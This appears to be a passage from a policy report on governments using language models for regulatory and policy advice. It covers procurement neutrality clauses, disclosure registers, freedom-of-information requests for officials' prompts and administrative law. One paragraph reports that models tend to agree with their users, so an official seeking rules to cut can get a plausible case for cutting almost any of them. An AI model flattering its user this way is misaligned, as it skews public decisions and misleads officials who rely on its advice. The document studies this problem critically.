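In its defence, the administration said it was exploring many ways to deregulate and hadn't approved a single plan. The housing department said the tool was meant to add to its staff's judgment, not replace it. The general idea is also defensible, since agencies rarely have time to reread old rules and a model can help by finding, for example, a reporting requirement for a program that closed in 1995. But staff would need to ask it a different question, such as "which rules refer to programs that no longer exist?", and they could check each answer quickly.

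The Department of Transportation mainly wanted speed. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials there wanted to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and that the department's general counsel told staff they didn't need a perfect rule, only one that was "good enough". Ascher reports that the department called its initiative the "point of the spear" of federal AI use.

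How good a draft needs to be depends on what happens if the rule is wrong, as Rudner argued with his examples of the drug and the belt buckles. The department regulates aircraft and pipelines as well as paperwork, so a single standard for all its drafts would be a mistake. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it’s easy to skip the thinking." As they draft, officials work out which exceptions to allow and which objections to take seriously.

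Ascher thinks agencies can still use language models to review literature, explain competing positions and find weaknesses in proposals. Models make mistakes, but so do the subordinates whom senior officials have always had to supervise. One difference is that models tend to agree with their users, so an official told to find rules to remove can get a plausible argument for removing almost any of them. Ascher therefore suggests that reviewers see the prompts as well as the drafts.

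DOGE didn't last long enough to finish its plan. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office said it no longer existed as a central body. Ascher, writing in 2026, still describes rescinding half of all regulations as a DOGE proposal, and using Gemini to write rules as something the Department of Transportation was reportedly planning. But the idea has spread. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

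### Which failures become visible?

The four scandals make fabricated sources look like the main danger of using AI in policy advice. They may be, but the cases can't show it, because false sources are far easier to discover than skewed weights. Suppose AI causes 40 serious cases of each. Outsiders discover half of the false sources, but only one of the skewed weights:

share of known cases that involve false sources = 20 / (20 + 1) = 95%

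The numbers are invented, but they show that two equally common problems can look very different in the news. If skewed weights are rare, the real proportions could be close to what the news suggests, but nobody can tell from a list of scandals.

All four documents were also public. A university lecturer could look up Tromsø's sources because the municipality had asked for comments on the plan. Most advice to ministers stays private, so even a false source may go unnoticed if the few readers don't check it. This is another reason not to use the number of known cases to estimate how often AI fails.

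Chat logs can reveal more, when people can get them. Records requests in Washington state produced thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations, including some used to write policy documents, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. A log includes the official's questions, so readers can spot leading ones. It won't necessarily include the weights the model gave to different considerations, because the model may never have stated them.

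Correct numbers from real sources can also sway a decision. According to Giske and colleagues, the newspaper iTromsø used its own AI tool to extract each school's cost per pupil from budget documents, and the municipality then included the newspaper's figures in its report. The figures showed that rural schools cost more, but not how to weigh that cost against a child's longer journey to school.

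Fabricated sources may become rarer as more tools search real documents and link to them. This would be a clear improvement, but it would also remove a useful warning sign. In Tromsø, PwC reported that the plan hadn't shown how it weighted its principles, but only after the invented books had led to an investigation of the whole project. ChatGPT may have had nothing to do with that omission. PwC could identify it because the council had written down its principles in 2021, which provided a public standard to compare the plan with. If the plan had cited only real books, the consultation might have gone ahead without anyone asking how the writers had chosen the eight schools.

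## What do government purchasing rules require of suppliers?

A government buying an advisory tool can use the contract to make the supplier test the tool for slant, disclose the results and fix any problems it finds. US federal agencies now have to do some of this, because a 2025 executive order requires them to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The contract terms written since then deal mainly with political slant. An agency would probably have to write its own test to find out that a tool always uses the same discount rate.

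### From an executive order to a contract

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements the order and quotes its two principles.

The first requirement is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual and analytical questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requirement is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

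The order restricts only judgments that developers encode "intentionally", which leaves out much of what matters in policy advice. Fish and colleagues found that models' choices imply very different discount rates, but probably nobody at the companies chose those rates. A developer could therefore honestly say that it had encoded no judgment about the future. The exception for judgments the user can see is more helpful. It allows a tool to make a value judgment and disclose it, for example by writing "this analysis counts every dollar equally".

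The order instructs agencies and binds suppliers only through their contracts with those agencies. Memorandum M-26-04 tells agencies what to put in the contracts. It covers any language model an agency buys, for any purpose. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the same rules to them, and it exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies don't need contract terms for free open-source models, but they should check these models against the principles before using them.

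Starting 11 December 2025, agencies had to include the terms in new solicitations. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract.

### What must a supplier hand over?

M-26-04 tells agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what the product is and isn't for
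- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that violate the principles

This is a low bar. Large developers usually produce the first three anyway, and OMB accepts a general inbox as the fourth. An agency that wants to know about slant needs the memorandum's optional list, which includes:

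- system prompts, particularly instructions for questions where information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation"
- training steps that affect how factual the answers are
- the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests, such as paired prompts
- scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones
- any training that took place outside the United States
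- changes made to satisfy another government's regulations
- filters, fine-tuning or other changes added by a reseller

System prompts are probably the most useful item for seeing how a tool handles contested trade-offs. If the prompt includes the instruction "recommend the option with the highest net benefit, without distributional weights", the agency learns before buying that the tool counts every dollar equally. But a tendency that comes from post-training won't appear in the system prompt, and the developer may not know about it.

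The memorandum suggests that agencies may need more documentation for models that the public uses, which makes sense for a chatbot that answers questions about passports. But only officials use a tool that drafts options papers, so a buyer who follows this suggestion might ask for just the four minimum items, even though the tool's slant could affect a national policy.

OMB also gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for staff to report answers that violate the principles. This should catch an answer that insults a political party. It is much less likely to catch a value skew, because a skew shows only across many papers, and an official who receives one draft in favour of a road charge has no violation to report.

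An agency can terminate a contract for default only if the supplier refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified, so one slanted answer isn't enough. To be able to terminate on these grounds, agencies should label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while the executive order stays in force until a president revokes it.

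### How the Department of Energy wrote its clause

M-26-04 leaves the wording of contracts to each agency. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an 8 May letter to its contracting officers, provides a ready-made clause. The clause is stricter than the executive order in one important way, as it says an AI system must not, unless asked, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint".

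This sentence doesn't mention intent, so if tests showed that a tool always sided with industry when nobody asked it to, the supplier couldn't defend itself by saying nobody had planned it. The wording is close to the definition of value skew, although the parties could still argue over whether a 7% discount rate is a "viewpoint". An economist who thinks future people should count as much as present ones would say it is.

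The clause also makes several of OMB's optional disclosures mandatory. The supplier must run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and must recheck compliance every year. On request, it must describe the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. It must also give written notice before making changes that are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety.

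If the department finds a material failure, it can send a written notice. The supplier then has a set period to submit and carry out a plan to fix the problem at its own cost. If the supplier doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the tool, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or pursue other remedies, including termination. These steps let the department address a moderate slant, for which ending the whole contract would be excessive.

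Before a purchase, the office requesting a tool must assess its likely impact, including how to test it for bias and how people will oversee it. High-impact systems need legal review and the chief AI officer's agreement. A system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect things like civil rights, safety or critical infrastructure. An office could argue that a drafting tool never meets this test because an official makes the decision. The clause makes that argument easier by having suppliers acknowledge that AI outputs are "advisory only". Green's objection to human oversight rules applies here, since calling outputs advisory doesn't stop them from shaping a decision.

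The letter also leaves large gaps. It applies only to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. Common commercial products with AI as a minor element may also be exempt, and the letter gives Microsoft Word and Excel as examples. An official who drafts an options paper with an assistant built into Word might therefore be using a tool that no neutrality clause covers.

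### The three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the government use, so its terms can apply to far more suppliers than the Department of Energy's. It published two drafts of an AI clause in 2026 and then a final version, which takes a different approach to neutrality.

| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
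| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Must ensure it | No general duty |
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | Must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Notice of changes that materially increase bias | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal methods | At any time, revealing methods only if it acts on the results | The right to run automated tests |
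| Suspending the tool | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the tool | Reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It repeated the order's ban on encoding ideological judgments but omitted the exception for judgments the user can see. A supplier whose tool openly applied a distributional weight would have had reason to worry, because the weight is meant to account for equity and the draft no longer explicitly protected suppliers who disclosed such judgments to users.

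In the June draft, GSA removed the example but made the duty stricter. Suppliers now had to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The draft also listed possible sources of slant, such as the choice of training data, fine-tuning, the documents a model retrieves, and system prompts. In return, suppliers gained some protection. GSA would have to send written notice and allow time for a correction before terminating a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

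The final version, in GSA memo RGO-2026-01, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when it answers requests for facts or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses to examine.

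Suppliers can estimate the penalties more easily than before. If GSA terminates a $2 million order for cause, the supplier owes at most $500,000 towards the cost of removing the tool. But officials can suspend the tool at any time, and the earlier wording about fixing a problem is gone. This gives them considerable power over a company that depends on federal sales.

GSA also changed which uses of AI the clause covers. The final text expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features, so it could cover a writing assistant that Energy's letter might exempt. But it doesn't usually apply when a contractor uses AI internally and delivers only the finished work. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft might have covered a consultant who put government data through a language model to prepare a report. The final clause probably wouldn't apply to a consultancy that wrote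 a US report the way Deloitte wrote its Australian welfare review, unless the contracting officer had decided otherwise.

The final clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that the agency can apply across many contracts before it finishes formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule after another round of public comments. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add the clause in a November update to its main schedule of contracts, which many agencies buy from.

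GSA doesn't plan to publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new text. In a July version of the memo, GSA (2026) instead encouraged people to use AI tools to compare its regulations. Anyone who compares the versions of the AI clause this way will rely on a model to detect that the new text omits a sentence about neutrality.

### Do agencies still have to demand neutrality?

GSA can't cancel an executive order or an OMB memorandum, so agencies that buy through its contracts must still follow both. M-26-04 requires every solicitation or order for a language model to include terms "addressing compliance" with the two principles, but the terms don't have to repeat the principles.

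*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to GSA's final clause, explains that the clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods tied to them on request. GSA could reasonably argue that this requirement, together with its own tests for bias, addresses compliance with the principles. A stricter reader could answer that a contract can't address compliance with a neutrality principle without requiring neutrality.

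A cautious agency could settle the question by adding its own neutrality term to an order. Until OMB or a court clarifies the rules, a supplier may have a firm duty to make a model neutral by default under an Energy Department contract, but only a duty to make reasonable efforts at factual answers when it supplies the same model under a GSA contract.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of the principles. She told Will that the executive order limits how far GSA can go, but that the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

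### Who decides what counts as ideology?

The oldest objection to the neutrality rules is that suppliers can't know what the rules require. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and worried that officials might use the phrase as code for refusing to work with suppliers whose content they dislike.

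The road charge shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose one tool applies a distributional weight of 2.46 and advises against the charge, while another counts every pound equally and advises in favour. If nobody asked for either weighting, both tools have made an unsolicited value judgment. A tester who considers unweighted sums normal will flag only the first tool as ideological, while a tester trained on the British Green Book might flag only the second. A test for "unsolicited ideological content" therefore partly measures how far a tool's defaults are from the tester's own.

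The June draft's duty to "ensure" neutrality would also have put every supplier in breach to some degree, if Fisher, Appel and colleagues are right that no AI system can be fully neutral. Officials could then have chosen which suppliers to punish. A duty of reasonable efforts avoids this problem because a supplier can meet it. Energy's clause still has the problem because it says suppliers "will ensure" that default answers favour no viewpoint, although its correction period softens the effect.

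The government can reasonably answer part of the criticism by saying that a buyer may specify what it wants. An agency that tells a tool to use a 3% discount rate is making a policy choice that officials can defend in public. This argument is strongest when the specification is written down, and weaker when the supplier never sees the standards used in a test.

Secret tests have an advantage because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them. The software trade group BSA wanted the government to use widely available evaluation methods instead of its own undisclosed standards. GSA proposed a compromise in its June draft, under which the government would reveal its methods only when it relied on them to act against a supplier. An agency could also publish the standard, such as "state the discount rate", and keep only the questions secret.

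Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the pared-back final clause broadly and put pressure on a supplier, but that the clause gives officials less opportunity to do so than the drafts did. That seems right for the written duties. But the wide right to test and the power to suspend a tool at any time matter more than before, because they no longer depend on a stated neutrality standard that a supplier could cite in its defence.

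A vague rule can also make a tool less useful even if no one enforces it. The safest way for a supplier to avoid "unsolicited ideological content" is to train its model to say less about contested questions. An official who asks about a road charge might then get a list of effects that doesn't mention fairness, even though most of the argument in the city is about fairness.

### What can a reseller know?

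Agencies often buy a model through another company, such as a reseller or a firm that builds it into a larger product. That company may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that the information available will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate through that company.

The GSA drafts put most of the risk on the company that held the contract. The March draft made that company responsible for any business that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, subcontractor or not. The June draft gave separate duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that these duties would apply to companies that weren't party to the main contract. Pullin and colleagues added that some of these companies might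 not know they were supporting federal work.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with strong objections to the clause. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. In the final version, duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and can show compliance with written assurances from them.

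Nvidia's principle makes sense for most of the clause, which is about keeping government data safe, because a company that never receives the data can't leak it. But the principle doesn't work for slant, which comes largely from how the developer trained the model. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer never sees any government data and may have no duty to report anything, even though it is most likely to know how post-training changed the model's answers.

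Suppliers also object to disclosing changes they made to satisfy foreign law. BSA asked GSA to drop this requirement, or to limit it to systems specially modified at a foreign government's request. A company that sells one version worldwide might otherwise have to list many small changes, most of them irrelevant to an American agency. The disclosure could still be useful for an advisory tool, because an official comparing trade policy options ought to know if the developer trained the model to avoid a political subject because of another country's censorship rules.

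### How other countries' purchasing rules treat slant

Purchasing rules elsewhere tend to treat bias as unfair treatment of people and contain little about slant in advice. The European Union's model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, have one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version follows the EU's AI Act, which requires checks for biases in data that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about benefits and asylum but not policy advice in general, so the lighter version would normally fit a tool that drafts options papers.

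Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to test for unintended bias and to secure access to a supplier's software for testing. But it covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about particular people and businesses, not policy advice such as a paper on fuel duty. Britain's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* tell buyers to look for bias and other limitations in the data before they choose a supplier.

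Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes two sets of model clauses, one for AI systems that agencies buy and one for suppliers that use AI while providing a service. The second set is relevant to reports like Deloitte's, which GSA's final clause mostly does not cover.

None of these texts has a rule on ideological neutrality like the American one. Suppliers therefore avoid disputes over what counts as ideology, but a British or Canadian department worried about a tool's political slant, or about how much weight it gives to different groups, would have to write its own contract term.

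### Would any rule detect a fixed discount rate?

Suppose an agency buys a tool that uses a 7% discount rate whenever the user doesn't name one. In the first section's worked example, without distributional weights, the tool will always recommend option A over option B, which pays more but later. It would recommend B if the rate were 3%. The table shows how the American requirements would deal with this.

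| Requirement | Would it reveal the 7% rate? |
|---|---|
| Model card | Only if the developer had measured the rate |
| Disclosure of system prompts | Only if the rate is written in the prompt |
| Paired-prompt tests | No, because the tool can argue equally well for A and B |
| Tests with ambiguous questions | Possibly, if the grader checks whether the answer states a rate |
| Reports from users | Only if a user already suspects a problem |
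| Notice of changes that increase bias | No, because the rate hasn't changed |
| Summary of the model's steps | Yes, if the summary includes the rate |
| The government's own tests | Yes, if an agency writes a suitable one |

The duty to answer factually doesn't help either, because the tool's arithmetic is correct and "A has the higher present value" is true at a 7% discount rate. Nor does the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, since people who have all the facts can still disagree about how much the future should count.

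The notice rule could fail to alert agencies even if the rate did change. In Fish and colleagues' tests, the rate implied by Google's Gemini roughly doubled between two versions, but a supplier that looks only for political bias would have nothing to report. The March draft had a more useful provision, under which suppliers would make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn. An agency could have asked both models the same policy questions and compared the answers.

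The March and June drafts also required a record of the steps between a question and its answer. An official can repeat and confirm a calculation recorded as "discounted at 7%", whereas an entry such as "compared long-term value" omits the rate.

The government's right to run its own tests is the best option in the final clause, because the government can choose which factors to examine. A test for the discount rate would be simple. An agency could ask the tool to choose between $100 million in year 5 and a larger sum in year 25, with the same households receiving the money, and raise the later sum until the tool switched. The switch should come at:

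later sum = 100 × (1 + r)^20

That is about $181 million at a rate of 3% and $387 million at 7%. If a tool still chooses the earlier payment when the later one reaches $300 million, its implied rate is above 5.6%. The agency would need to repeat each question several times because a model's answers vary, but a program could run the whole test in minutes.

Finding the discount rate wouldn't prove that the supplier had broken the contract, because none of these rules specifies which rate to use. American regulatory guidance does, however. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls for agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. An agency could write a contract that requires a tool to state its discount rate and show both results whenever it compares a regulation's costs and benefits over time, unless the user asks for something else. A reviewer could then quickly check a draft for compliance without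 having to decide whether 7% is ideological.

A similar term could cover distributional weights. A term for missing options would be much harder to write, because an agency can't list in advance every alternative a good adviser would think of.

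## What must agencies disclose, and what does administrative law add?

Most disclosure rules for government AI target systems that help decide individual cases. Tools that only advise on policy often fall outside these rules or appear in a public list with little detail. Freedom of information law covers officials' chats with such tools in principle, but departments have several grounds for refusing requests. The older duties to give reasons and consider consultation responses apply to policy advice more directly than most of the new AI rules do.

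### Which advisory tools must appear in Britain's register?

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that British public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 of them. Central government has had to take part since February 2024.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that deals directly with the public or has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The policy limits the second test to operational decisions about individuals, organisations or groups. It generally excludes analytical models that support broad policy-making, such as one that forecasts road use.

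However, the policy's annex gives a language model that summarizes consultation responses for officials as one example of an advisory tool that needs a record. The government counts this as direct interaction with the public because the model does the first analysis of the responses. Civil servants who occasionally use Copilot to summarize meetings don't need a record. The annex doesn't mention tools that compare options or draft advice to ministers. A department could reasonably treat these as support for broad policy-making and leave them unrecorded, even though they may influence a decision more than a summary of consultation responses does.

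The policy also excludes some public bodies that don't serve the public directly. It gives as a likely example the National Infrastructure Commission, which then advised the government on long-term infrastructure.

### What does Consult's record tell a reader?

The record for *Consult* is fairly detailed. It names the model (GPT-4o), describes each step, links to the code and gives the results of an early test. In that test, the two policy advisers chose the same themes only 62% of the time, which helps a reader judge Consult's own score. The Incubator for AI also acknowledges in the record that the model may be biased and that its reasoning is hard to explain. It published the record while it classed Consult as pre-deployment, before the policy required one.

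But the record describes the tool, not its use on a particular policy. Someone who responded to a consultation on a new road can't learn from it whether Consult sorted their response, which themes it assigned or what officials changed afterwards. The incubator lists no appeals process, reasoning that the tool makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department.

Parts of the record are also out of date or easy to misread. It dates from May 2025, shows no later update and mentions only a few test users, although Consult has since processed 38 live consultations. The entry under "external supplier involvement" is "No". The incubator did build Consult itself, but a reader who saw only that entry would not learn that the tool depends on a model made by OpenAI and hosted by Microsoft, both American companies.

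### The American and Canadian lists

US agencies compile yearly AI inventories, currently under OMB's memorandum M-25-21 (2025). These inventories include some advisory tools, such as software that sorts public comments, but agencies must report their testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for "high-impact" uses.

Under the Biden administration, agencies had to give details of AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Under the Trump administration's test, the AI must be "the principal basis" for an outcome. A drafting tool could have met the old test, but an agency can argue that it fails the new one because an official makes the decision. The Energy Department's similar wording leaves room for the same argument.

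Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. About 207 had met the earlier test, and 32 of those lost their special status in 2025. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. One of the downgraded tools sorts threats at FBI field offices. The inventories also lacked some of the required information about managing risks for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed.

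Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they use a system, but only if the system makes or supports decisions about particular people or businesses. Canada's public AI register, launched in November 2025, isn't limited to automated decisions, so it can include advisory tools. Like a British record, an entry can show that a tool exists without showing which papers officials wrote with it.

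### When does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. General policy advice isn't on the list. Even within a listed area, the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, provided they don't profile people.

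Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They cover systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

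Article 50, a less prominent part of the Act, is more relevant to policy work. It requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. A ministry's published summary of a consultation could fall under this duty. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so most ministries could avoid the label by having an official read the summary first. Confidential advice to a minister isn't published, so the duty doesn't cover it.

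### Why do the rules focus on individuals?

The British register and the Canadian directive would both cover a transport department's use of AI to help decide whether one driver qualified for an exemption from a road charge. But the department might not have to disclose anything under either of them if it used AI to help decide whether every driver should pay the charge.

| Rule | Tool that sorts consultation responses | Tool that drafts options papers |
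|---|---|---|
| UK register | Covered | Probably not covered |
| US inventories | Listed, usually without risk details | Listed, usually without risk details |
| Canada's directive | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU high-risk rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| Freedom of information law | Covered, with exemptions | Covered, with exemptions |

Lawmakers have a good reason for this focus, since a driver who is refused an exemption needs to know how the department decided and may have nobody else to argue their case. A road charge usually goes through public debate and a vote, but the people debating it often see the proposal without the options or weights in the advice behind it.

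### Can people request the prompts?

Britain's Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request recorded information from a public body. In early 2025, someone used it to ask for the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary. His department, DSIT, refused at first because separating his official prompts from his personal ones would have cost too much, but it suggested a narrower request. DSIT's *Response* (2025) to the narrower request contains his official prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

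Most of Kyle's questions had little to do with policy. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and how to explain antimatter. He also asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including a lack of government support. It also suggested awareness campaigns, affordable products, grants and subsidies, training, and collaborations with tech companies, though he hadn't asked for solutions. Kyle's wording implied that slow adoption was a problem, and every suggestion was a way to speed it up. ChatGPT didn't mention leaving businesses to decide for themselves, or what the subsidies would cost. Nothing in the release shows that Kyle acted on the answer, but it shows how the wording of a question can narrow the options.

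Later requests failed. One asked for any prompts that four other ministers in the department had entered into ChatGPT or any other generative AI. DSIT confirmed that it held relevant information but refused the request as "vexatious", here meaning too burdensome, because the material it would want to withhold was scattered throughout a large volume of data. In reply to another request, DSIT said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. Both answers could be true if those ministers had used other AI tools. DSIT refused a third request, about chatbot use by ministers across the government, because the search would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work.

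These requests were refused partly because they were too broad, and the department suggested naming a minister, a chatbot and a range of dates. But people can only do that if they have some idea of who used which tool and when, and the public registers rarely include that information.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, has since clarified the law in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance dated October 2026. The ICO tells public bodies that the act covers both the text staff generate with AI for work and the prompts they use. If a tool saves its chats, the public body must search them when it receives a relevant request. The body should also move official material from the tool to its own records system. It can't withhold a chat just because the model's answers are inaccurate.

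An exemption for policy-making could still keep many chats private. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO decided that the Home Office could withhold its evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications, partly because the information related to forming government policy. The exemption fits chats about a fuel duty paper even better, because the asylum tools concerned individual cases. But the public body must weigh the public interest in disclosure, and once it has made a decision, the exemption no longer covers the statistics that informed that decision. A department might therefore have to release Consult's theme counts even if it can withhold an AI-drafted options paper.

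American agencies rely on a similar exemption, the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions that officials exchange before a decision. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the US housing department used the privilege to withhold more than 100 documents about how its DOGE team used AI to choose regulations to change or remove. The department treated the prompts themselves as deliberative.

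The lawyer Steve Zansberg reports in *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, 2026) that Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chatbot conversations on similar grounds, while the Texas transport department released its employees' conversations. As of September 2026, no US court had published a decision on whether public records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots.

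Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, sued four agencies for records of their plans to use AI in deregulation. MeriTalk reports that the group's concerns include a proposal by the federal personnel office (OPM) to have AI analyse public comments on a civil service policy. In their January 2026 answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the agencies denied all the allegations they didn't specifically admit. The pending case could lead to a ruling, but it doesn't appear to have produced one yet.

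### Should prompts and drafts be public?

Zansberg argues that a chatbot's output depends on the prompt, the training data and the program, so the public is entitled to know about all three, just as it is entitled to know which people helped form a policy. Prompts can also reveal misconduct. Reporters in Washington state used public records to uncover alleged bid-rigging in officials' conversations with ChatGPT. They also found that half of a funding letter from the mayor of Bellingham was copied word for word from the chatbot.

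Internal documents can show what officials wanted a tool to do. FedScoop reports that a presentation released by the US housing department pitched an AI tool called SweetREX for the "extermination" of federal housing rules. Comparing the first draft with the final version shows how much an official changed.

The main argument against disclosure is that officials need somewhere private to test bad ideas. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act, later complained that it could discourage frank discussion between ministers and officials, according to The Guardian. An official who expects to see a prompt in a newspaper might avoid asking for the strongest argument against the minister's plan, which is one of the better ways to expose a slanted draft. Officials might also switch to tools that keep no record, leaving the public with less information than before.

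The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts an official writes before a decision, because they can reveal unfinished thinking. It is weaker for the model's answers, which don't become less frank because a journalist might read them. It is also much weaker for the system prompt, which may influence every paper the tool drafts without revealing what any one official was thinking. An instruction to leave out distributional weights, for example, is more like part of a published manual than a private conversation.

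### Can a court object to a missing option?

US courts can strike down a regulation if the agency didn't explain it properly or ignored an important part of the problem. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had dropped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected most manufacturers to choose belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the decision unlawful, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. If officials relied on a tool that left out an equally obvious option, they could lose in court for the same reason.

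US courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it. If an agency learns during a lawsuit that its tool used a 7% discount rate, it can't defend the rate with a new justification. Stating and explaining the rate in the rule would have been much safer.

Ministers have no general duty under English law to explain their policies, but a consultation may have to mention alternatives to be fair. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), a London council had consulted on cutting support for people who struggled to pay council tax. The Supreme Court held that the consultation was unlawful because it didn't tell residents about other ways to cover the shortfall, such as raising the tax or using the council's savings.

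Administrative law can address an agency's failure to consider alternatives, which registers and contract terms largely miss. But courts generally require agencies to consider only the more obvious or realistic alternatives, and someone has to bring a case. These duties also rarely help when policy advice leads to a new law, a budget or no action at all, as much of it does.

### Would an unchecked AI summary be lawful?

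No court appears to have ruled on this as of late 2026, so any answer has to rely on cases that didn't involve AI. In the earlier example, 60 of the 2,000 responses about a new road mention that it would cut off a Traveller site. An AI summary omits this point, and nobody checks the summary against the responses.

If this were a US federal regulation, the agency would have to answer every significant comment. A comment is significant, roughly, if accepting it would require a change to the proposal, no matter how many people make the point. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a national air pollution rule because the agency probably hadn't given a reasoned answer to a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. If the Traveller site would require a different route and the agency failed to mention it, a court could overturn the rule on that ground alone.

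American law is less strict about who reads the comments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence for the person who decides, and courts rarely investigate how officials reached a decision. An unchecked summary would therefore probably be acceptable if it happened to include every significant point, but the agency would risk relying on one that didn't.

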